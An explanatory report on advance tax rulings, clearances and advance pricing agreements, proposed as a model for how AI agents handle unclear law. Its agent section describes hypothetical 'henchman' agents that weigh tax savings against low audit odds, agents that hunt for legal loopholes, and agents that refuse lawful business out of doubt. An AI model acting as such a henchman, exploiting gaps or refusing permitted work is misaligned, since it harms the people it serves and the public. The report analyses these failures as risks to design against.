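# Advance tax rulings and cooperative compliance as models for clearing AI agents' decisions

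## What does it mean to clear a tax position in advance, and why consider it for AI agents?

Pre-clearance means getting a tax authority's view on an action before taking it. Tax authorities include the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the United States and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) in the United Kingdom. Usually, a firm does business, reports it in a tax return, and finds out later, if at all, whether officials agree with how it applied the law. Many countries also let firms ask first, and companies do so for mergers, cross-border transfers and other transactions where misreading the law would be expensive.

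Legal scholars and computer scientists want AI systems that act for people and firms to obey the law, but these systems will face cases where nobody can yet say for certain what the law requires. Tax authorities have long answered questions of this kind before anyone acts.

### Why tax law leaves room for doubt

A tax position is the view a taxpayer takes in a return on how the law applies to a set of facts. For example, a taxpayer might deduct the cost of a van as a business expense, or leave a payment out of income because it was a gift. Most positions are uncontroversial. According to HMRC's *Purpose, scope and background (part 1)* (2025), most people can satisfy themselves that a return is right by checking their records, reading the published guidance and, if necessary, consulting an adviser.

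The hard cases arise because legislators sort payments into categories, such as royalties or capital expenditure, and give each a different tax treatment. Businesses then write contracts that the legislators never had in mind. The facts may vary gradually from one category to the next, but the tax bill changes abruptly at the boundary.

Competent advisers can differ widely on how to tax the same arrangement, as a bottling contract in Australia shows. Schweppes Australia made and sold PepsiCo drinks, using flavour concentrate it bought from a PepsiCo subsidiary. The contracts also let it use the brands and other intellectual property at no separate charge. One adviser would say the payments were only for concentrate, because that is what the contracts priced and what the bottler received. Another would say some of the money must pay for the brand, because a bottler gets little from the concentrate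 without the right to sell the drink under a famous name. That part would be a royalty, on which Australia charges a withholding tax when it goes to a foreign owner.

Judges disagreed in the same way. *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (High Court of Australia, 2025) recounts that the trial judge found the payments were partly for the intellectual property, and that a majority of the appeal court disagreed. *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* (Pasialis and Wang, 2025) reports that the High Court then ruled for PepsiCo by four judges to three, with the majority holding that the bottler paid for concentrate only. All seven judges agreed that no royalty withholding tax was payable in any event, because the American companies that owned the brands had neither received nor derived the money.

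### Evasion, avoidance and honest doubt

Nobody in that case had hidden anything. Tax evasion is illegally escaping tax that is due, typically by concealment or false statements, such as a bottler forging its invoices. Tax avoidance is reducing tax through lawful or arguably lawful arrangements, often against the purpose of the rules. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) associates it with contrived transactions with little purpose except a tax advantage, and places it "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". Honest uncertainty can arise without concealment or contrivance, when a taxpayer knows the facts of an ordinary transaction but cannot tell which of two readings of the law a court would adopt.

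Avoidance is much harder to tell apart from honest uncertainty than either is from evasion, because in both cases the taxpayer maintains that the law permits the result. The Australian tax commissioner's second argument against PepsiCo was that the arrangement was a scheme for diverting profit. PepsiCo's side saw it as an ordinary supply contract, and a majority of the High Court rejected the commissioner's second argument too.

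HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) estimates the tax gap, the difference between the tax that should in theory be paid and the tax that is, at £59.2 billion for 2024–25, or 6.4% of the total due. The 2025 edition attributed 12% of the previous year's gap to "legal interpretation", against 14% for evasion and only 1% for avoidance. Legal interpretation covers cases in which the taxpayer's reading of the law and HMRC's lead to different amounts of tax. A definition quoted in Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure to come to terms with the tax gap* (2018) includes as examples the VAT due on a particular supply and the division of profits within a group of companies. HMRC calls the breakdown illustrative, and it has since revised the total for that year upwards. The category also seems to assume that HMRC's reading is correct, although the PepsiCo litigation shows that a tax authority's reading can be wrong.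 Even as a rough figure, though, 12% suggests that disagreement about what the law means accounts for more of the gap than the avoidance schemes that attract most of the publicity.

HMRC thinks a taxpayer who is genuinely unsure how to read the law should file on the reading they believe a court would most likely uphold. An arguable reading is not enough, and taxpayers should not file on one they think a court would probably reject. If the reading is "novel", meaning that no court or tribunal has considered it, HMRC recommends that the taxpayer tell it what they have done. These are HMRC's opinions about existing law, and *Taxpayers encouraged to ensure returns are correct and complete* (2025), from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, points out that taxpayers have no obligation to follow them.

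Sometimes the arguments are so evenly balanced that even good advice cannot settle a tax question. HMRC's *Examples of legal uncertainty and extracts from legal proceedings (part 3)* (2025) describes a director who sells shares in a company that built and ran a hotel. A tax relief depends on whether the company had been trading for two years, and legal authorities conflict on when such a business starts to trade. The director decides that the relief is probably due, claims it, and attaches a note explaining the doubt and how much tax depends on it.

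### Acting first and asking first

The director followed the usual order, in which a taxpayer acts, files a return, and may then face an audit and perhaps go to court. Under self-assessment, taxpayers work out their own liability, and the return normally settles it. English judges have described the return as the final determination of what a person owes unless someone amends it, HMRC opens an enquiry, or HMRC later discovers that the assessment was too low.

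Audits are uncommon. The IRS closed 497,621 examinations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Compliance presence*, but that is a small share of returns. Big Ideas for Small Business, drawing on the agency's annual data book, gives examination rates of 0.57% for corporation returns and 0.36% for individual returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023. Most doubtful positions therefore stand because no official looks at them. Firms that are examined may wait years for an answer. The High Court gave judgment in August 2025 on PepsiCo assessments for the years to June 2018 and June 2019, too late for a company to redraft the contract.

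In pre-clearance, the firm first describes what it plans to do, and the authority states how it would treat the plan. The firm then goes ahead, changes the plan or drops it. How far the firm can rely on the answer depends largely on its binding effect, which is the extent to which the authority must keep to it, provided that the firm stated the facts fully and correctly. The firm learns the authority's view early, but a court may take a different view. If PepsiCo had asked the Australian tax commissioner about its bottling contracts beforehand, it might well have received the answer that four High Court judges later held to be wrong.

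An advance ruling is one of the three main ways to clear a tax position. It is a tax authority's written statement, on request, of how the law applies to a taxpayer's stated facts, usually for one planned transaction. British officials call it a clearance, and the American form is the private letter ruling, which the IRS issues to a single taxpayer.

In an advance pricing agreement (APA), a taxpayer and one or more tax authorities agree how the taxpayer's corporate group will set its transfer prices for several years. Transfer prices are the prices that companies in the same group charge one another for goods, services, loans or rights, and they determine how much profit appears in each country.

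Cooperative compliance is an ongoing relationship in which a firm discloses its tax risks early and the tax authority answers quickly and audits less. Large British businesses, for example, can have a named Customer Compliance Manager at HMRC. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads HMRC's guidance as implying that a company need not add explanations to its return if it has already discussed the doubtful point with that manager and HMRC has agreed in writing that no more information is needed.

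### AI agents and unclear law

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks for a person or organisation. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who, instead of hiring staff, has a team of agents run a new company without human oversight. It points out that, whatever legal status such agents have, their conduct will in practice either comply with the law or break it. Nearly every contract an agent negotiates has some tax consequence, even if the agent never handles a tax return, so tax law is hard for agents to avoid.

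The firm behind the agent cannot be sure of its legal position either. In the registration statement for its share offering, the AI developer Anthropic told investors that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions could create binding obligations for the user or the firm deploying it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes this passage as a sign of how unsettled the question remains.

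One response is to build obedience to the law into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes "law-following AIs", AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, even when their users want them. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that obey the law only as far as doing so serves their principals. In tax, a henchman would weigh the money it could save against the chance of an audit, and at an examination rate of 0.57% it would often find the risk worth taking. HMRC's standard rules out that calculation, because the taxpayer must consider what a court would decide if it heard the case, however unlikely a hearing may be.

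The article's case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and it gives the core of criminal and constitutional law priority over specialised fields such as tax. But it also raises a problem familiar to tax officials, that agents required to stay within the law will have strong incentives to find gaps in it, including gaps that legislators would close if they knew of them. A law-following agent would refuse to evade tax but might be very good at avoiding it legally.

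Even an agent that is not looking for loopholes needs a way to proceed when the law is unclear. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on designing AI systems around legal rules and methods, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) accept that law will sometimes be an incomplete guide. They suggest that agents borrow lawyers' techniques, such as reasoning from earlier cases and applying the accepted canons for reading statutes. Better reasoning would reduce the number of doubtful cases, but it would not have decided the hotel director's, where the doubt came from the competing authorities. In such a case, an agent can guess, refuse, ask its user, ask a lawyer or ask the authority.

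Letting an AI agent guess how the law applies can be reasonable. *Law-Following AI* accepts that an agent should sometimes take an action that may turn out to be illegal, and considers having it predict what a court would decide, which is close to what HMRC already asks of human taxpayers. The article would not let the agent base its prediction on bribing a judge or hiding evidence. The greater worry is that an agent will guess without noticing that it lacks what it needs to judge. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes a tendency among AI systems that assess claims for public benefits to reach a decision where a competent official would wait for more facts. One of HMRC's examples is a manufacturer that pays a large sum to change the terms of a contract, does not know whether the payment counts as capital or as an ordinary running cost, and considers assuming it is a running cost.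 HMRC regards a return based on that assumption as a failure to make best efforts, and would presumably take the same view if software had made the assumption. Many firms may also use the same model, and a single bad guess would then appear in all their returns.

An agent that refuses to act whenever it is in doubt can still break the law by failing to do something the law requires. In *AEI Group*, a British tribunal case of 2015, a company said that it could not file its corporation tax returns because the law was uncertain and it might make a false declaration. The judge disagreed, saying that the person who signs need only use the best information available and can point out the uncertainty to HMRC. Where the law does not require action, refusing loses the firm lawful business. An agent that declined the PepsiCo bottling contracts for fear of tax on a hidden royalty would have turned away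 a deal on which no such tax was payable.

The user is the obvious person for an agent to ask about a doubtful tax position, because the user knows the facts and the commercial purpose. In Britain, the taxpayer also stays responsible for the return even after paying a professional to prepare it. But users often know less tax law than the agent does, and they gain from a favourable answer. An agent that accepted its user's word on every doubtful point would in those cases act much like a henchman.

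A lawyer can offer an agent legal knowledge and a somewhat detached view. *Law-Following AI* expects agents to consult human lawyers in some situations, but warns that doing so for every legal question would "dramatically decrease" their efficiency. It suggests instead that specialist AI lawyers could advise at the agent's own speed, somewhat like the "Counselor" in Cullen O'Keefe's designs for law-following AI. However quickly the advice arrives, the tax authority has no duty to agree with it.

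The last of the five is the authority, and only its answer can bind the body that would otherwise bring the challenge. Passing a question to a person or an authority instead of deciding it is called escalation. The delay is considerable for an agent. HMRC (2026) usually replies to clearance requests within 28 days, but it takes longer over complicated ones and currently needs about 12 weeks for VAT. The firm also has to reveal its plans to get an answer. And an authority may be too obliging. In 2014, journalists exposed Luxembourg tax rulings, in what became known as LuxLeaks, that had served multinational companies at other countries' expense.

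## How does a taxpayer obtain a ruling on a planned transaction?

*Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (International Monetary Fund [IMF], 2004) distinguishes advance rulings, which answer one taxpayer's request, from public rulings, which give general guidance on how an authority reads the legislation. *Introducing an Advance Tax Ruling (ATR) Regime* (Waerzeggers and Hillier, 2016) reports that taxpayers can get an advance ruling in nearly all member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies.

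The process is easiest to follow in the United States, because the IRS publishes full instructions and reissues them every year. The current version, Rev. Proc. 2026-1, appears in the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) and covers requests received since 29 December 2025. Lawyers in the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel write the rulings, called private letter rulings, and each area of tax law has its own office. The auditors who later examine the taxpayer's return work elsewhere in the agency.

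Other kinds of advice cost less, but they are of little use when a plan's tax treatment is uncertain. IRS staff may discuss a question by telephone, but this advice does not bind the agency. An information letter is free and describes well-established law without applying it to specific facts. A determination letter costs $275, but the IRS issues one only where existing law already settles the question, and normally only after the transaction has taken place.

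### What the IRS will answer

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to spin off its paint business, which means giving its own shareholders the shares of the subsidiary that runs it. If the plan meets the conditions in section 355 of the US tax code, neither the company nor its shareholders owe tax on the transfer. If it fails, both may owe tax, and by then thousands of people own the shares.

The company's advisers first have to find out whether the IRS will rule on the question. Each year the agency publishes lists of subjects it refuses to rule on. The main list has well over a hundred entries, and the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) contains a separate list for international questions.

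Many of the IRS's refusals to rule concern questions of fact. It will not rule on whether a salary is reasonable, whether a house is someone's main home, or whether a payment is a gift. It will not ordinarily decide whether stock has been abandoned. It also will not decide whether a taxpayer is carrying on a trade or business, although it will accept the taxpayer's own statement that they are or are not, and rule on what follows from it.

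Other refusals keep the IRS from approving tax avoidance in advance. It will not rule on transactions whose principal purpose is to reduce federal taxes. It also will not say whether a transaction satisfies the economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to deals that change little except the tax bill, or whether a plan would expose the taxpayer to a criminal penalty. If the government has just lost a court case on the issue, the IRS will not rule until it decides whether to accept the decision or keep litigating.

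The IRS can also decline a request because it lacks the staff. When it does, it promises to treat other taxpayers who ask about the same issue the same way, and to consider adding the issue to the list.

A tax-free spin-off must have a genuine business purpose, but under these lists the IRS will not rule on whether a particular spin-off has one unless the doubt is about the law rather than the facts. The paint company could therefore get a favourable ruling on everything else and still face an auditor who doubts its reasons for the deal.

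Whether the IRS will rule also depends on how uncertain the law is. It generally refuses to issue "comfort" rulings on points that published law already settles, although it makes an exception for spin-offs and some other corporate transactions. It is willing to rule where the answer seems reasonably certain but not free from doubt. Where the answer is not reasonably certain, it may rule if it thinks doing so best serves tax administration. If an issue needs a new regulation, the IRS usually waits for the regulation. A ruling is therefore easiest to get when there is only a little doubt. A taxpayer facing evenly balanced legal authorities, like the British hotel director, would depend on the IRS's discretion.

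The IRS does not rule on alternative versions of a transaction or on hypothetical cases, so the paint company has to settle on one plan before it asks for a ruling. The IRS also ordinarily does not rule on requests that trade associations make on behalf of their members.

### Preparing the request

The company can begin with a pre-submission conference, a meeting or call with the IRS lawyers before it formally applies. The lawyers agree to one only if they have time and the company gives its name and actually intends to request a ruling. They generally want to see a draft of the request first. Their comments do not bind the IRS. Asking for them carries some risk, because if the company then decides not to apply, the lawyers may send their views on the issue to the auditors responsible for its returns.

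The request must state all the facts relating to the transaction, including the business reasons for it, attach true copies of the contracts and other documents, and explain how the important facts in the contracts bear on the question. The company must also disclose whether the same issue arises in any of its earlier returns, whether the IRS has examined those returns, and whether it or a related company has asked about the issue before. For deals with a related party abroad, it must say whether the ruling might fall into certain categories, such as transfer pricing. The IRS can share its rulings with other countries under tax treaties.

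In its legal analysis, which comes next, the company states the result it wants, cites the authorities that support it, and says whether the law is uncertain. The IRS "strongly" encourages applicants to cite contrary authorities as well, or to state that there are none. Disclosing contrary authorities is optional at first, but in complex or novel cases the IRS may require it and can refuse to rule if the applicant does not comply. The agency also warns that leaving out significant contrary authority will delay its answer.

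The taxpayer must include with the request a declaration, made under penalties of perjury, that the request "contains all the relevant facts" and that those facts are true, correct and complete. The company's lawyer or accountant may sign the request but not the declaration. If the taxpayer is a corporation, the declaration must be signed by an officer who has personal knowledge of the facts and whose duties go beyond obtaining rulings. The IRS can then hold a specific person responsible if the facts are false, which matters because its lawyers do not audit the facts before they rule.

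The fee for most rulings is $43,700. A taxpayer with gross income below $400,000 pays $3,450, and one with gross income from $400,000 up to $10 million pays $9,775. Companies in the same group that need substantially identical rulings pay $4,370 for each one after the first. The IRS estimates that the paperwork takes an applicant 80 hours on average and up to 200 hours. At the hourly rates of American tax lawyers, a large company may well spend more on preparing the request than on the fee.

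### Waiting for the answer

An IRS lawyer contacts the company within 21 days after the request reaches the right team and, where possible, says whether the ruling is likely to be favourable. If it looks unfavourable, the lawyer will tell the company whether minor changes to the plan would help, but will not redesign the deal. The company is entitled to one conference. When the IRS asks for more information, the company has 21 days to provide it, unless it gets an extension. If it misses the deadline, the IRS closes the file and charges another fee to reopen it. Towards the end, the IRS may ask the company to write a first draft of the ruling.

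The IRS sets itself no general deadline for issuing a ruling. Troutman Pepper (2022), a US law firm, put the usual wait at six to nine months. Jones Day wrote in *IRS Updates Fast-Track Program for Certain Corporate Tax Rulings* (2023) that taxpayers often waited six months or longer. These are practitioners' estimates, and waiting times may have changed since.

The IRS rarely handles a ruling request ahead of earlier ones. It may agree to do so when an outside event, such as a hostile takeover or a court deadline, forces the taxpayer to act quickly. It will not do so just because the company has already set a date for completing the deal.

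Corporate transactions have a quicker route. In 2022 the IRS began a pilot that aimed to answer some requests within 12 weeks, and *Rev. Proc. 2023-26* (2023) replaced it with a new programme. To use the programme, a company must submit its own draft of the ruling.

The IRS has also tried to save time by answering narrower questions. From 2013 it ruled only on the significant legal issues within spin-offs and certain other corporate transactions, not on whether the whole transaction qualified for tax-free treatment. It started ruling on entire spin-offs again in 2017 and stopped issuing the narrower rulings in 2024. Taxpayers and their advisers then complained about the time rulings took and their scope, and the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) brought the narrower rulings back for requests made after 5 May 2026.

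A company that wants one of these rulings must state the legal question as narrowly as possible and explain why the closest authorities do not resolve it. The paint company could ask about a single doubtful condition in section 355, but it would have to state that, to the best of its knowledge, the spin-off met all the others. The IRS would express no opinion on the overall tax result, but it keeps the right to rule on other parts of the transaction, including against the company.

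### Withdrawal and publication

Before issuing an unfavourable ruling, the IRS tells the company its conclusion orally and gives it ten days to withdraw the request. Withdrawing avoids a formal ruling against the company, but the IRS's lawyers generally still notify the auditors responsible for its returns, and may tell them what they thought of the plan. They generally do not notify the auditors if the company confirms in writing that it has abandoned the transaction, or if the lawyers had not yet formed an adverse opinion when it withdrew. The IRS might not refund the company's fee.

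A taxpayer has no right to appeal the lawyers' decision to a higher official. A company that believes it is right can go ahead with the transaction and defend its reading of the law if an auditor challenges it. If it received an unfavourable ruling, it must attach the ruling to its tax return, or at least identify it there.

The IRS opens rulings to public inspection after deleting names and other identifying details. The company proposes the deletions, giving a legal basis for each, and has 20 days to object if the IRS intends to disclose something the company wanted deleted. It can also ask the IRS to delay disclosure, for example until the deal is complete. The public record is probably skewed towards favourable rulings, because many taxpayers withdraw their requests when they hear that the IRS is about to rule against them.

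Other taxpayers can read a published ruling but cannot rely on it. A competitor that copied the paint company's spin-off in every detail would have no protection if the IRS later changed its position, and a tax adviser cannot use one client's ruling to protect another. The paint company's shareholders can rely on its ruling, but only for directly related items in their own returns.

This restriction follows from the way the IRS produces rulings, though it may seem unfair to the competitor. Its lawyers work from one applicant's account of the facts, and the published version may omit a detail that the answer depended on. The restriction also limits how much tax the government loses if a ruling is wrong. When the IRS wants to settle a point for everyone, it publishes a revenue ruling, which officials and taxpayers can use as a precedent. Advisers still study private rulings for clues about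 how the agency thinks.

### What can undo a ruling

A letter ruling protects the taxpayer only if the transaction matches the one the IRS approved. When auditors examine the return, they check that it reflects the ruling, that the stated facts were accurate, that the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as proposed, and that the law has not changed since the ruling was issued. If all of this holds, the auditors should apply the ruling. If they think the ruling is wrong, they have to refer the matter back to the lawyers.

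Misstated facts are the clearest ground for losing protection. If the paint company's directors left out of the request that they were already negotiating to sell the subsidiary, and the sale would have affected the answer, the IRS would revoke the ruling retroactively. The company would then owe tax as if it had never received one. The same applies if the facts at the time of the transaction differ materially from those in the request, even if nobody meant to mislead. When a ruling covers a continuing series of actions, a change in the controlling facts can also end protection.

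The IRS can revoke a ruling because it has changed its view of the law. In principle, a revocation applies to every year still open for assessment, but the IRS can choose to limit its retroactive effect. It generally does so if the ruling concerned a planned transaction, the law has not changed, and the taxpayer relied on the ruling in good faith and would otherwise be harmed. For a continuing arrangement, the ruling normally protects the taxpayer until the IRS revokes it. For example, a taxpayer with a ruling that certain regular payments were tax-free would owe no tax on payments received after the ruling and before its revocation.

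A new statute, tax treaty, Supreme Court decision or regulation can also override a ruling, but a proposed regulation cannot. In most circumstances, a new regulation does not affect a particular transaction that the taxpayer completed in good faith, relying on a ruling.

A company that completes its deal before the ruling arrives has no protection against retroactive revocation, because it did not rely on the ruling when it acted. To get that protection, the paint company has to delay its spin-off until the IRS replies.

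A closing agreement offers more security because it is a final settlement between the IRS and a taxpayer on a specific issue, and the agency can reopen it only for fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact. It costs the same $43,700 for a planned transaction, but the taxpayer has to give good reasons for wanting one and show that it would not harm the government's interests.

### Clearances in the United Kingdom

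British law gives taxpayers a right to a "statutory clearance" in certain cases. Under the Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992, for example, a company planning to acquire another in exchange for its own shares can ask HMRC to confirm that an anti-avoidance rule will not apply. HMRC has 30 days to decide, and if it requests further details, the 30 days run from when it receives them. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the company can take the application to a tribunal. The clearance is void if the company did not fully and accurately disclose the material facts.

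For many other questions, a taxpayer can request a non-statutory clearance. HMRC gives one when there is genuine uncertainty about how the law applies, but refuses if it thinks the purpose is tax planning or avoidance. It charges no fee and usually replies far sooner than the IRS.

A non-statutory clearance gets its force from the doctrine of legitimate expectation rather than from statute. Under this doctrine, courts can stop a public body from unfairly going back on a clear assurance. In *MFK Underwriting*, a 1989 case about the taxation of index-linked bonds, the court held that taxpayers could hold the Inland Revenue, HMRC's predecessor, to an assurance only if they had disclosed everything and the assurance was clear and unqualified. The taxpayers lost because officials had given no such assurance.

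Since 1 July 2026, HMRC has offered the largest investors a separate service. Its *Advance Tax Certainty Service* describes a binding clearance for projects with at least £1 billion of qualifying expenditure in the UK over their lifetime. The company that incurs the spending, or one that controls it, usually applies. Companies that share a project can nominate one of them to apply for all.

The company first sends HMRC an expression of interest, either to a dedicated address or through its Customer Compliance Manager. The two sides meet to discuss the project, and the company then submits its request in writing. They meet again to agree which questions the clearance needs to cover. HMRC then reviews the request and, if it accepts, issues the clearance. It aims to do this within 90 days of the formal submission, although complicated cases may take longer.

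One application can cover uncertainties about corporation tax, VAT, income tax, stamp duty land tax (a tax on property purchases), PAYE (the rules for deducting tax from wages), and the Construction Industry Scheme (the rules for deductions from payments to subcontractors). This is useful for a project such as a new factory, which raises questions under most of them. Transfer pricing is excluded because advance pricing agreements deal with it.

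HMRC says the clearance applies from before the final investment decision until the company makes the relevant tax return. The company therefore still has to file that return and apply the clearance correctly in it. A project of this size may take years to build and change considerably in that time, so the company would presumably also need to check that what it built matched what it had described to HMRC, and go back to HMRC if it did not.

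It is too early to judge the service. A company that applied on the opening day should have had an answer by about the end of September if HMRC met its target, but no figures on applications or clearances seem to have been published. The £1 billion threshold will keep both numbers small.

### Who should decide?

The IRS and HMRC have a stake in the rulings they give, because they also collect the tax. They may lean towards the answer that brings in more money, or towards one that pleases an important investor. In Sweden, rulings come from a separate body, the Council for Advance Tax Rulings (*Skatterättsnämnden*), whose members the government appoints.

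Under a Swedish act of 1998, a taxpayer can apply to the council for a ruling on its own tax if the answer matters to the taxpayer or to the uniform application of the law. The Swedish Tax Agency is the opposing party and argues for its own reading. Either side can appeal the ruling directly to the Supreme Administrative Court. Once the ruling is final, it binds the Tax Agency and the administrative courts if the taxpayer chooses to invoke it, unless a change in legislation affects the question.

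The Swedish system can settle doubtful law before anyone acts, which an American letter ruling cannot do. With a procedure like Sweden's, PepsiCo could have put its question to a court while it could still redraft the bottling contracts. The tax authority also benefits, because it can challenge a ruling it considers too generous.

A separate body also has drawbacks. An appeal delays the answer, possibly until the transaction no longer makes commercial sense. The council decides on the facts in the application and does not investigate them, so it is no better placed than the IRS to answer questions that depend on disputed facts. The Tax Agency must still check later that the taxpayer did what the application described. The country must also find specialists for the council in addition to those in its tax authority, which may be difficult in a small country.

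Countries also differ on whether to publish rulings. The United States and Sweden publish them without names, while HMRC keeps its clearances confidential. In the 2016 technical note, the IMF warns of inherent risks in the spread of confidential rulings that are not published or otherwise reported. If outsiders cannot read rulings, they cannot check whether an authority treats similar taxpayers alike. Having an independent body make the decision would not by itself solve that problem.

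| Channel | Who may ask | Cost | Time | Binding effect | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private letter ruling | Any taxpayer, on its own tax, outside the no-rule lists | $43,700; $3,450 or $9,775 for those with lower incomes | Often six months or more; 12-week target for some corporate rulings | Binds the IRS if the facts were right; revocation usually not retroactive | Yes, without names |
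| UK clearances | Taxpayers covered by a clearance statute, or with genuine uncertainty | Free | Usually 28 to 30 days; longer for VAT and complicated cases | By statute, or through legitimate expectation | No |
| UK Advance Tax Certainty Service | Projects with at least £1 billion of UK spending | No fee listed | 90-day target | Binds HMRC until the relevant return is made | No arrangements listed |
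| Swedish council | Taxpayers, on their own tax, where the answer matters to them or to uniform application | Application fee | Months; longer on appeal | Binds the Tax Agency and courts once final, if the taxpayer invokes it | Yes, without names |

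## How do advance pricing agreements work?

HMRC leaves transfer pricing out of its new clearance service because advance pricing agreements (APAs) already cover it. These agreements fix the method a group of companies uses to set its transfer prices, which are the prices the companies charge one another.

### The arm's-length principle

Tax law generally requires companies in the same group to charge one another what independent firms would have charged for the same transaction, a rule known as the arm's-length principle. According to EUbusiness, all EU member states follow this principle, but their tax authorities interpret it differently.

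Suppose a group has a factory in a country that taxes profits at 25% and a distributor in a country that taxes them at 10%. The factory makes one million units a year at a cost of €50 each and sells them all to the distributor. The distributor spends €15 a unit on warehouses and sales staff, and sells to shops for €100. An independent factory and distributor would have agreed on a price of €80, but the group sets it at €60.

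| | Price of €80 | Price of €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's profit | €30 million | €10 million |
| Distributor's profit | €5 million | €25 million |
| Tax in the factory's country (25%) | €7.5 million | €2.5 million |
| Tax in the distributor's country (10%) | €0.5 million | €2.5 million |
| Total tax | €8 million | €5 million |

The group earns €35 million before tax either way. The lower price moves €20 million of that to the distributor and saves €3 million in tax. An independent factory would not have accepted €60, because it would have given up €20 million to an unrelated company. Inside a group the owners lose nothing by this, so the law requires the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on.

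### Why the law accepts a range of prices

It is often hard to find out what unrelated companies would have done. If the factory sold the same goods to an unrelated distributor, that price would be good evidence, but many factories sell only within their own group. Advisers and officials then usually compare profits instead of prices. They take the simpler of the two companies, here the distributor, and look at what independent distributors earn for similar work. Americans call this the comparable profits method. Agreements signed in 2025 used it for 86% of dealings in goods and intangible property, according to the IRS's annual report on APAs in *Internal Revenue Bulletin No. 2026–16* (2026).

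Independent distributors earn different profits. Suppose the advisers find twenty of them, with operating profits between 1% and 11% of sales, and the middle half earn between 3% and 6%. APAs commonly aim for this middle range, called the interquartile range, or for a point inside it. The group's distributor has sales of €100 million, so it should earn between €3 million and €6 million, which means paying the factory between €79 and €82 a unit. A price of €80 would be acceptable, but at €60 the distributor would earn 25% of sales, far more than any of the independent firms.

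Even within the range, charging €82 instead of €79 moves €3 million of profit a year to the factory's country, which collects €750,000 more in tax. The range also depends on judgement. If an official excludes four of the most profitable distributors as too different from this one, the top of the profit range falls, so the lowest acceptable price rises.

### Why agree on a method beforehand?

Suppose the group charges €79, and three years later an auditor in the factory's country insists on €82. That country then taxes another €3 million of profit for each year, although the distributor's country has already taxed that profit and may not refund anything.

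Tax treaties usually let the two authorities negotiate such cases through the mutual agreement procedure. According to the OECD (2025), transfer pricing cases took 30.9 months on average in 2024, and 76% of cases of all kinds ended in full resolution. The group may already have been through a long audit by then. HMRC's *Transfer Pricing and Diverted Profits Tax statistics* (2026) give an average age of 41 months for the transfer pricing enquiries it settled in 2024–25.

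Another advantage, according to the IRS's *Procedures for Advance Pricing Agreements* (2015), is that the two sides can agree on a pricing method before either fully knows how much tax it will produce. Once the accounts are finished, each side can see which method favors it. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the applicant has to show how its proposed method would have worked in recent years, and talks can last so long that some of the years the agreement covers are over before anyone signs.

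### Why a second tax authority helps

In a unilateral APA, the group makes an agreement with only one tax authority. A bilateral APA is based on an agreement between two authorities under a tax treaty, and a multilateral APA involves three or more authorities.

A unilateral agreement leaves the other country free to disagree. Suppose the distributor's country alone approved the price of €60. It would collect €2 million a year more than at €80, while the factory's country would lose €5 million without any say. The European Commission has brought cases against several pricing rulings that single countries had given.

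Each euro added to the price brings the factory's country €250,000 a year and costs the distributor's country €100,000. When both tax authorities take part in the negotiation, an official who is too friendly to the company or misses something faces another official with a reason to object. This also protects the company, because neither authority can claim more of the profit without persuading the other to give it up.

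Both negotiators must follow the treaty's arm's-length standard rather than haggle freely, according to IRS rules reproduced in Kluwer International Tax Blog's *IRS issues new competent authority and advance pricing agreement procedures* (2015). They could still split the difference to close a case, and outsiders would find it hard to tell because the IRS keeps APAs confidential.

The check is weaker when one of the countries taxes the profit lightly or not at all, because that country has little revenue to defend. Two authorities might also agree on a price at the expense of a third country. The IRS gives the example of an American distributor that buys from a group factory abroad and resells most of the goods to another group company in a third country. Before agreeing to the price the distributor pays the factory, the IRS may also examine the resale price, and it can make its agreement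 depend on bringing in the third country.

Both the IRS and HMRC prefer bilateral agreements. If a treaty would allow a bilateral or multilateral agreement, a company applying to the IRS for a unilateral one must explain why, for example because the other country has no APA programme. The IRS can refuse, and if it signs, it may later decline to help the company avoid double taxation on the same issue. The Netherlands tightened its requirements for unilateral APAs in July 2019, and requests for bilateral and multilateral agreements rose in 2025, according to the *Dutch Ruling Practice Annual Report 2025* (2026) by Meijburg, a Dutch tax advisory firm.

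### From request to signature

An American subsidiary that distributes machines for its Japanese parent, for example, can first consult the IRS informally and anonymously. If its case involves a business restructuring or certain transfers of intellectual property, it must also file a memorandum under its own name before it applies. At this stage, the IRS now offers an optional review and tells the company whether an APA is the best way to get certainty. International Tax Review's *IRS introduces new review procedures for APAs* reports that the review takes around four weeks.

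In its request, the company names the transactions it wants to cover and proposes a pricing method. It describes what each company in the chain does, which assets it uses and which risks it bears, such as the risk that the machines do not sell. It also has to show how it searched for comparable firms, including how many it rejected at each step, so that officials can see whether it dropped firms that weakened its case. The IRS estimates that a request takes 60 hours to prepare on average, which seems optimistic given that its estimate for an ordinary letter ruling is 80 hours.

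A team of IRS officials, normally including economists, then questions the company. The company should be ready to give each authority anything it gives the other, which makes it difficult to describe the subsidiary to the IRS as a simple reseller and to the Japanese authority as the creator of a valuable brand. The IRS team presents its view to the company and to the Japanese officials, and the two authorities try to agree. Under some treaties, a deadlocked case goes to arbitration. Otherwise the IRS may give up or sign a unilateral agreement with the company. The company has no right of administrative appeal if the IRS refuses to begin or continue, but it can withdraw at any time before it signs.

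The agreement lists critical assumptions, facts that must stay true for the method to remain reliable. The standard ones are that the company's business and its accounting practices will not change materially. The subsidiary in this example might break the assumption about its business if it began designing its own machines, because ordinary distributors would no longer be a fair comparison. Assumptions can also concern the industry or the economy, and some bilateral agreements include one about the company's profitability.

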